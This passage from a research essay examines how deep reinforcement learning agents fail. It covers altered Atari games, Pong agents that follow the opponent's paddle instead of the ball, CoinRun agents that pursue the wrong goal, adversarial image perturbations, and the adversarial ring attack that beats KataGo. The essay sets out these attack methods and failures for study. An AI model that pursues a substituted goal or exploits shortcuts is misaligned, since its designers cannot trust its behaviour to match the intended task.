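Giving the agents the same 15 minutes would change little. At 60 frames per second, that is 54,000 frames, or about 1/3,700 of their original training. With this study's PPO settings, that allows roughly ten updates. The agents would almost certainly still lose, but the result would mainly confirm the accepted view that deep RL learns slowly.

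A more informative experiment would run longer and compare the trained agent with a new one learning the variant from scratch. If the trained agent recovered in a hundredth of the time the new one needed, Marcus could still say that its concepts weren't robust, but it would be hard to say that it had none. If it took as long as the new one, his stronger conclusion that it had no concepts would be much more plausible.

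Witty and colleagues ran a limited version of this test. They froze the convolutional layers of their Amidar agents, changed the rule for enemy movement, and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps. The agents that had coped best with modified boards did not consistently do best after retraining. Performing well zero-shot and relearning easily seem to be different abilities, so an agent that scores low zero-shot may still relearn easily.

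### JAXtari: more changes, with a caveat that matters

Such experiments used to take a lot of computing time. The remakes in JAXtari run on a graphics processor, and Delfosse and colleagues report that a PPO agent learning from pixels completes 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average. Researchers can also edit the remakes' rules directly, which allows changes that HackAtari can't make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo.

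Their own test was again zero-shot. They trained PPO on 15 unmodified games, three times each, and ran each agent ten times on every available modification of its game. Performance fell on most of the modifications. On several games, it fell even when the modification only simplified the game or changed how objects looked without affecting the gameplay.

This extends the HackAtari result to independently written games, but the overall figure is hard to interpret. The paper warns that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation. Some make the game harder, such as one that shrinks the paddle in Breakout and one that makes the ship in Gravitar burn fuel five times as fast. Others punish the agent for catching fish in Frostbite or for punching monkeys in Kangaroo, and a frozen agent cannot detect that the rewards have changed. A fall in performance on any of these counts towards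 "most modifications" just as a fall after a harmless recolouring does.

Delfosse and colleagues also report the average size of the change regardless of direction. Gains raise this average as much as losses do, and noise raises it too, so the fact that it stays well above zero is not a sign of the consistent collapse they infer from it. The agents had also trained for only 10 million steps, a fifth of the usual amount, and without sticky actions. The result is good evidence that PPO trained in this way is brittle, but not of how often a fully trained agent fails on changes that people would find trivial.

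### Agents that receive the objects

If agents fail because they never pick out the objects, then giving them the objects should help. Vicarious tried this with A3C in 2017 and saw only a partial improvement. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tried it more systematically with a method called OCCAM. A detector draws a box around each object, and the program blacks out everything else before the image reaches the network. There are four versions:

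- **Object masks** keep the picture inside each box, including its shading.
- **Binary masks** turn every box white, so that only position and size remain.
- **Class masks** give each type of object its own shade.
- **Planes** put each type of object in a separate image.

For comparison, another agent received no image at all, only a list of numbers such as each object's position and size.

These agents held up well when the colours changed. HackAtari's scores for the same kinds of agent show how much of this is due to the input. With a red paddle and ball in Breakout, ordinary PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. PPO with binary masks went from 259 to 256, but a binary mask contains no colour, so the agent received practically the same input as before. With object masks, which keep the new shade, the score fell from 216 to 99. Removing colour from the input may be good engineering, but the stable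 score that results isn't evidence that the agent learned what a paddle is.

Changes to the gameplay reach the agent whatever the mask, and here the improvement mostly disappears. PPO with binary masks fell from 33 to 0 in Freeway with stopped cars, from 8,425 to 0 in Kangaroo without enemies, and from 290 to 4 in Frostbite with still ice. These agents had a white box for every car and every floe, and they had still learned a policy that worked only when the boxes moved in the usual way. (The mask agents had trained on 40 million frames and ordinary PPO on 200 million, so their scores are not strictly comparable.)

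In Pong with the lazy opponent, ordinary PPO fell from a perfect 21 to −4, because such agents rely on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Agents using the four kinds of mask scored between 8 and 20. The agent with the list of numbers dropped to −21, the worst possible score, although its input described the objects most explicitly. In the OCCAM paper, Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masks helped because a convolutional network favours what is close together in the image, and the ball is close to the agent's paddle when it matters. If so, the benefit comes from combining objects with this bias towards nearness. They add that the effect is inconsistent across games.

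Masks can also remove something the agent needs, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as an object. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks black out the walls of the maze. The agent with object masks still scored 5,880 in the original game, against 3,174 for ordinary PPO, so it must have learned where the walls are by playing in that maze. In HackAtari's test with a different maze, an agent of this kind fell from 5,195 to 281. In River Raid, the masks hide the riverbanks. On a variant called Linear River, the agent with object masks dropped from 7,939 to 2,904, while ordinary PPO, which could see the banks, dropped only from 7,849 to 6,689.

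SCoBots, agents that apply a decision tree to the properties of the objects, had the best results. Their scores fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, and in Freeway they crossed 41 times with the cars stopped, up from 30. But their scores on some standard games were already low. On standard Breakout they scored 21, while ordinary PPO scored 391. They also failed on most of the remaining gameplay changes.

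Delfosse and colleagues cite "Do object channels improve robustness in deep reinforcement learning?", a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, as one attempt to add object information to pixel input. They say such approaches can improve robustness without revealing which assumptions an agent has learned.

Blüml and colleagues still consider objects and other human-like assumptions the most promising approach, and the colour results partly support this. But the scores don't show that building in objects is enough to fix the problem. An agent can receive every car as a labelled box and still learn only what to do when the boxes move as they did in training. Schema Networks also had a planner and rules that applied anywhere on the screen, either of which may have mattered more than the objects. The obvious next test would be to run a planner of that kind on HackAtari's variants.

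## Agents that take the right action for the wrong reason

The Pong agent that lost every point to a lazy opponent received the ball's coordinates at every step, but it had learned to base its moves on something else.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For a game-playing agent, this means relying on a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. The agent picks the right action for as long as the cue and the task go together. (The problem is not peculiar to games, since *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports language-model agents that choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt.)

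In the HackAtari paper, Blüml and colleagues conclude from the agents' falling scores that deep RL agents consistently learn shortcuts. But other defects also lower scores, so a low score alone can't show which defect an agent has.

### Five agents and a frozen opponent

In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the ball gets past the other player. Suppose the opponent freezes mid-game. The table compares five imaginary agents that all did equally well in the normal game.

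| What the agent learned | What it does when the opponent freezes |
|---|---|
| A robust rule: meet the ball | Keeps returning the ball |
| A shortcut: stay level with the opponent's paddle | Drifts towards the height of the frozen paddle, and misses by more the further the ball is from that height |
| No concept of a ball, only links between whole screens and movements | Moves erratically on unfamiliar screens, following neither the ball nor the opponent |
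| A wrong goal: hit the ball into the corner that the opponent usually leaves open | Returns the ball skilfully into that corner, even if the frozen paddle is now blocking it |
| A memorised sequence of movements | Carries on with the sequence, and misses once the ball takes a new path |

The last four could all score worse than before, so a researcher has to look at how the paddle moves. Even then, a shortcut can be hard to tell from a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by what the training got wrong, since a shortcut policy is a way of acting, while a wrong goal amounts to a different reward function. An agent that stays level with its opponent might have either. Putting a new obstacle in its path would help to show which, because an agent that pursues an outcome should find another way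 to reach it.

An agent can also use a shortcut and still have the concept. It might represent the ball accurately but give it little weight when choosing a movement. An agent that follows the rule "stay level with that paddle" is also tracking an object, though the wrong one. The rule works at every height and in rallies the agent has never seen, so it is broader than the "specific contingencies for particular scenarios" in Marcus's argument.

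### How a Pong agent comes to follow its opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a shortcut of this kind in ordinary Pong. It arises in four steps:

1. The game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The paddle therefore tracks the ball with a small delay.
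2. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle almost match. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames and found a correlation of 0.996.
3. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable indicator of where the ball is.
4. An agent that moves level with the opponent's paddle nearly always meets the ball. It goes on to win points, and training reinforces the movements that led to them.

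The discovery came from SCoBots, the decision-tree agents, because a person can read which comparisons lead to each movement. In Delfosse and colleagues' example, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They then hid the opponent, which kept playing but no longer appeared in the agent's input. Both the SCoBots and the agents that learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. In the normal game, the pixel agents had averaged 16.4 points, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human player.

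Saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of the input that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that aims at the ball. But an agent that relies mainly on the opponent and slightly on the ball would produce a similar map, because the map shows that an object matters but not how.

Agents can learn to play the game well without seeing the opponent, so difficulty does not explain the failure. When Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots with the opponent removed from their input, the agents scored 17.5 in the normal game, about the same as the 17.2 scored by agents that could see it. The new agents could also play against a hidden opponent. In the OCCAM paper, Blüml and colleagues report that all four kinds of mask agent scored a perfect 21 with the opponent hidden, while the agent that received a list of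 numbers as input scored −20.88.

A lazy opponent stays where it last hit the ball. A nearly flat shot arrives close to that height, so an agent that follows the frozen paddle can still return it. This may be why ordinary PPO's score fell only to −4 in that test, although the agent with the list of numbers lost everything in both tests.

The pixel agents may have done badly because a screen without an opponent is unfamiliar, rather than because they follow the opponent. The Amidar agents also did badly on unfamiliar screens, with no known shortcut. A log of paddle positions could distinguish the two explanations. If an agent follows the opponent, then against a lazy opponent it should miss on the side of the frozen paddle, and by more when the ball is farther from that paddle. The SCoBots' shortcut is more certain because it is visible in their decision tree.

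### Every mixture earns the same reward

A simple formula shows why training on normal Pong does not correct the shortcut. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to the height

$$\text{aim} = w_1 \cdot \text{ball} + w_2 \cdot \text{opponent}$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from training, and heights are in pixels from the edge of the court. If the ball and the opponent are always at the same height in training, the aim is $(w_1 + w_2) \cdot \text{ball}$. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 then sends the paddle to exactly the right place and earns the same reward.

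Now let the opponent freeze at 20 while the ball arrives at 60.

| $w_1$ (ball) | $w_2$ (opponent) | Aim when both are at 60 | Aim with the opponent at 20 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60 | 28 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 60 | 80 | 20, on the other side |

With $w_2 = 0.8$, the agent aims at $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 20 = 28$, which is 32 pixels from the ball. In general, the error is $w_2$ times the gap between the ball and the opponent. The paddle in Pong is 16 pixels tall, so it reaches about 8 pixels either side of its centre. An agent with $w_2 = 0.2$ would be off by 8 pixels here and barely hit the ball, so a researcher who looked only at the score might call it robust despite its shortcut.

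In the real game, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle don't match perfectly, so training slightly favours following the ball. A correlation of 0.996 leaves $1 - 0.996^2 \approx 0.8\%$ of the variance unexplained. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels of the court, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and an estimate of its height from the opponent's paddle is typically off by about 4 pixels. That error is within the paddle's reach, so even an agent that followed only the opponent would rarely miss the ball.

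When the reward doesn't determine the weights, the learning procedure does. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) notes that gradient descent on a linear prediction problem, starting from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the formula above this is $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, because the two inputs are identical and each update changes both weights equally. If the opponent's signal reached the network twice as strongly as the ball's, perhaps because the paddle is larger and does not flicker, the opponent's share of the output would rise to $2^2/(1 + 2^2) = 0.8$. A deep network is not linear, so these numbers are only an illustration, but nothing in this process leads to $w_2 = 0$.

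One possible reason A3C fails with the offset paddle in Breakout is that it learned to aim at the paddle's usual row instead of the paddle itself, which would be a shortcut of the same kind. Both earn the same reward in the standard game, where the paddle never leaves that row.

### Cues in the scenery

Song and colleagues use "observational overfitting" for cases where an agent relies on features of its observations that have nothing to do with how the game works. They model an observation as

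$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s))$$

Here $s$ is the underlying state, $f$ shows it the same way on every level, $g_\theta$ shows it in a way that varies by level, and $h$ combines the two outputs. In a platform game, $f$ would supply the character and the monsters, and $g_\theta$ would supply the background.

They derive the same kind of ambiguity as in the Pong formula for a linear controller trained on a single level. The controller can put a weight $\alpha$ on the constant part and $1 - \alpha$ on the changing part. Every $\alpha$ is optimal on the training level, but only $\alpha = 1$ works on other levels. For a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent can't remove the unwanted component, so a gap between training and test performance is unavoidable.

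Song and colleagues' example from a real game is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which agents earned reward for moving right across 47 training levels. Saliency maps highlighted the clouds, which drift backwards as Sonic runs, and the score display and timer in the corner. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the score display and timer. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the same as an agent that saw the whole screen.

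Such an agent can't have learned about the obstacles on the screen, because it never saw them. It must have learned to match each reading of the display with a movement, which is close to memorisation.

Blacking out the display during training raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Since separate training runs differed by about 40, the improvement is probably real, but it is small. The agents still scored far below their training reward, so either they relied on other shortcuts or the display was never their main problem.

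Song and colleagues also tested memorisation directly by showing networks only the changing part of the observation, so no single rule could work on every level. The small network from the DQN work could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA's network could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of it couldn't memorise even two. So a larger network doesn't necessarily memorise more, and a network's design affects which solution it finds.

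An agent can also create misleading cues through its own behaviour, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls "policy confounding". When an agent keeps following the same route, things along it predict one another, though they wouldn't if the agent went another way. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the resulting shortcuts "habits". They work only on the agent's usual trajectories and can fail even though the game hasn't changed.

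This might explain why the Amidar agent collapsed when one line segment was already filled in. In the normal game, the agent always took the same route and the enemies moved on a fixed schedule, so the pattern of filled segments indicated where the enemies would be. The extra segment made that pattern misleading. Witty and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that agents with more random starts coped better, as the explanation would predict.

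### CoinRun: skilful play towards the wrong place

An agent that has learned the wrong goal should remain skilful after the change. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A program generates the levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. Only the coin earns a reward, but on every standard level, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end require the same behaviour.

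In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels while the intended goal did not.

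They present their rates only as a graph. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and give exact figures from 50,000 levels with a moved coin. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but this is weak evidence of partial success, because a crude program that kept moving and jumping to the right ran into the coin in 55.50%.

With so many levels, chance can't explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than this rate predicts. The coin may therefore have had some influence, though too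 little to make the agents turn back for it.

To find out what the agents were heading for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. This suggests that the actor had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall". The critic had learned something different, giving its highest values just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The actor and critic shared most of one network, so "the agent's goal" only loosely summarizes what that network had learned.

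Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence. For a path $\tau$ that the agent took, they compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over all possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent follows some fixed rule $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or rule. An agent has a wrong goal if its reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second.

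They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a path straight to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun depends on observing the agents' behaviour.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin loses so little reward in training. If an agent that runs right still gets the moved coin about 55% of the time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' baseline, it loses about $0.02 \times 0.45 = 0.9\%$ of the total reward. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the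 agent to find coins anywhere.

Such small changes are not always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute required different behaviour. Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. They also proved that an agent with the wrong goal can count as fully trained if this share is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible reward.

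The CoinRun agents are evidence against part of Marcus's account, because they could handle arrangements of obstacles they had never seen and so had learned more than responses to particular scenes. But they had not learned that the coin was the goal, and their training scores did not show this.

### Can the agent be at fault if training never drew the distinction?

An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's wins normal Pong 21 to 0. One can argue that the agent solved the problem it faced, and that "the wrong reason" just means a reason its designers did not have in mind.

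Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports this objection. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered, and Langosco and colleagues call the choice a failure only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

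The objection is right about blame, but Marcus's claim is about what the agent learned. An agent that aims at 28 when the ball is at 60 has not learned to meet the ball, even if the failure is understandable. The objection does make this failure weaker evidence of a limit of deep RL, since no method could learn a distinction that is absent from its data.

Blüml and colleagues reply in the HackAtari paper that people already have expectations about a game that settle such questions. They cite research showing that people have rough models of physics, represent causal interactions between objects and attribute beliefs and desires to others. A person playing Pong assumes that the paddle has to touch the ball and that the opponent is another player trying to do the same, so they keep watching the ball even if the opponent stops moving.

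Like the earlier experience Buckner points to, this advantage comes from outside the game. People's expectations can also mislead them. Geirhos and colleagues note that problems like shortcut learning also occur in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have done worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze partly because they had settled on a safe route through the old one.

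Networks also have built-in biases towards some solutions over others. The mask agents trained on the same Pong game as ordinary PPO, with the same reward, but performed much better against the lazy opponent. The different input must have led them to rely more on the ball.

A system that looks for causes can still learn a wrong rule. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, a program that searches the console's memory for equations describing how a game works. In Pong, COMET correctly identified the ball's speed. But it also concluded that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, because this rule is simpler than the true one and almost always fits. Dillies and colleagues propose to correct such errors by intervening, for example by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the rule still holds. A Pong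 agent can't do this experiment, since it controls only its own paddle.

In CoinRun, a person can identify the intended goal with very little effort. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent, ACE, explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate goals consistent with the original training, which were in effect to reach the right-hand end and to get the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on its own estimate of the chosen reward, ACE got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. A version that pursued both goals at once, without a human choice, got it in 65.42%.

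## Failures found by an adversary

Blüml, Witty and their colleagues chose changes that people would find small, then measured how much worse the agents performed. An adversary is a program that searches many changes of limited size for the one that lowers the agent's performance most.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, define such a search for the cooking game Overcooked:

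$$\min_{\hat{s}_0}\ \rho(\pi, \hat{s}_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(s_0, \hat{s}_0) \le \epsilon$$

Here $s_0$ is the normal starting kitchen, $\hat{s}_0$ is the altered one, and $\rho$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$. The distance $D$ is the number of small additions, such as an onion on an empty counter. Each addition could occur in normal play, but the search picks the most harmful combination it can find. Wang and Liu report that these combinations greatly reduced the rewards of standard agents.

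Changes found by an adversary, like hand-picked variants, can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. But a thorough search that finds no failures is better evidence of robustness than an agent's success on one hand-picked variant, such as a raised paddle.

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus cited one such search, from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), alongside the Breakout experiment. Both count against robustness, since one counterexample is enough to refute it, however someone found it. But a failure that takes a search to find is weaker evidence for his stronger conclusion that the agents have no such concepts at all.

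### Changes too small to see

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) on four Atari games. The game itself ran normally, but the attack altered each image before it reached the network. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the change $\eta$ to an image $x$ was

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right), \qquad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

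The bound means that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The loss $J$ is low when the network, with weights $\theta$, clearly favours the action it would normally choose. The gradient of $J$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would weaken that preference, and the attack shifts every pixel in the direction that weakens it.

In many cases, an adversarial perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's score by half or more. One step on a 256-level grey scale is about 0.004, so an ordinary screen could not display this change.

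If the network's output were a weighted sum of its inputs, with every weight of size $w$, the attack would shift it about 168 times as much as typical random noise of the same size. The input contains $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers, so changing each by 0.001 in the direction the attack chooses would shift the output by $28{,}224 \times 0.001 \times w \approx 28w$. Random changes would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only $\sqrt{28{,}224} \times 0.001 \times w \approx 0.17w$. A real network isn't linear, but the attack works by treating it as approximately linear.

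Another version of the attack limits the total change instead, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it could turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. In one Pong example, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed. This failure is some evidence that the network had learned to detect balls, since the most damaging thing the attack could add looked like one.

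### Natural changes and training against noise

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared an adversarial attack with simple image changes that require no access to the network. The comparison addresses the objection that agents would not meet adversarial perturbations by accident. The paper's measure, "impact", is performance change with the sign reversed and a fixed minimum score for the game replacing the random-play score, so an impact of 1 means the agent's score fell to that minimum. The agents used a refined version of DQN, and the image changes included rotations of 1.4 to 5 degrees and shifts of at most two pixels in each direction.

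| Game | Adversarial attack | Brightness and contrast | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| James Bond | 0.451 | 0.913 | 0.635 | 0.865 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| River Raid | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| Time Pilot | 0.567 | 0.663 | 0.581 | 0.623 |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the attack, so these agents are vulnerable to more than rare, carefully computed images. But Korkmaz used different settings for each game, and some are not subtle. The brightness change was mild in James Bond, where it turned a pixel value $x$ into $0.9x + 20$ on a scale from 0 to 255. In River Raid, it turned $x$ into $2.4x - 275$, which makes every pixel below 115 black. Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible, which is hard to accept for River Raid.

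Korkmaz also tested agents trained to resist adversarial noise. SA-DDQN, one such training method, adds a penalty when a slightly altered image would make the agent choose a different action. RADIAL, another, uses calculated bounds on how much such images can change the network's value estimates. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20, an adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent's barely changed.

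Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial noise mostly adds fine detail, so training against it protects the agent from changes in fine detail and may leave it more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness. The results for blur, which also affects fine detail, are mixed. In Bank Heist, blur had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary agent and only 0.003 on the SA-DDQN agent, but 0.985 on the RADIAL agent. Adversarial training can therefore make an agent less robust to some natural changes, but not to all of them.

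### Go: the same rules and board, but a strange opponent

These attacks alter what the agent sees. In Go, an adversary can cause failures with legal moves alone.

Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it.

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores continuations using the exact rules of Go. Researchers measure the amount of search per move in "visits".

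Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its own play improved.

The first adversary exploited a scoring technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which found a more interesting weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captured the ring. These were its results against KataGo without the fixed rule:

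| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the adversary still loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

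Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and coauthor of the paper, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. The same approach beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The weakness is therefore a general strategic one that doesn't depend on a lucky sequence of moves against a single network.

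### Defences, and where matters stand

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested longer training of this kind and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training the adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary won by capturing rings.

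| Defence | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

The first two rows involve different adversaries, so they don't show that the defence got worse. The defences did make some attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

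Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test a suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging groups, and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer failed too, so they suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore such positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the failure.

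They also found a "gift" attack that involves no ring. KataGo gives up two stones although the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but became less effective with more search. Pelrine also beat that version by hand, though KataGo was limited to one visit per move. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has a record of the game.

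In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any person. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and said afterwards that he could not be confident he would win consistently.

A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described chaotic moves that gradually wear the program down, even when it starts with nine extra stones. This resembles Pelrine's result, but Ke's description is too general to identify the attack.

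KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. *Transformers are here*, a later announcement from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, reported that KataGo's new transformer network misreads fewer complicated fights. Better analysis of ordinary fights does not show that the network can handle rings, and the 2024 transformer is a reason for caution.

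### A missing concept, or one with a hole in it?

Tseng and colleagues write that these Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn. Wang and colleagues call the weaknesses blind spots, which is compatible with KataGo having a concept of a living group that fails in certain cases.

KataGo's ordinary play supports the second view. To beat professionals, it must assess a vast number of positions it has never seen and judge whether the groups in them will live, which it could not do by recalling memorised responses.

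KataGo may lack the concept of a living group. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, whether or not it forms a ring, and a person who understands this can apply it to a ring without special training. KataGo may instead have learned a rule that usually gives the same answer. For example, a network that counts a group's empty neighbouring points by passing totals from stone to stone might count some twice when the stones form a loop, and so judge a doomed group safe.

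The defences also suggest that KataGo's understanding is patchy. Training it on some rings did not protect it from rings of a different size or with different stones inside, although people find these variants about equally easy to handle.

Evidence from inside the network is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Adversarial training changed those channels much as breaking the ring did. The network therefore responds differently to complete and broken rings, but this may reflect its mistaken evaluation of safety rather than a representation of the shape.

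A commenter on *Beyond the board*, an online discussion of the 2024 results, suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the program's search to find. The failure would then come from limited search rather than a missing concept. This may explain attacks that become less effective with more search, but it is a weaker explanation for the 56% loss rate at 65,536 visits.

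KataGo's search also complicates Marcus's explanation that the Atari agents failed because they lacked models of their games. KataGo plans with the exact rules of Go, but its network guides the search, so a bad judgement by the network can steer the search away from the moves that would reveal the danger.

KataGo seems better described as having an incomplete concept of groups than as having none, because its judgement of them works so widely. If a concept can be partly learned, KataGo has learned most of this one. But it's not quite the human concept, because it fails on a class of groups that a person can judge without learning a new idea.

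### People have illusions too

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. An adversary could use such pictures to make people misjudge length repeatedly, but we wouldn't conclude that people have no concept of length. Similarly, KataGo's mistakes about rings may not show that it lacks the concept it misapplies.

A person can measure the lines in an optical illusion and accept that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. KataGo's search similarly checks its network's initial evaluation, but KataGo usually lost even with ten million visits. People can also learn from being fooled, whereas KataGo was frozen, so the same attack could work in every game.

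However, nobody has searched for human weaknesses in the same way. The ring adversary trained for more than 2,200 GPU-days against copies of KataGo that could not adapt during a game. A Go professional would adapt and could not play millions of games, so people may have blind spots that a similar search would reveal. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still investigating whether people are immune to tiny image changes, and cite Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) on subtle manipulations that influence both human and machine perception.

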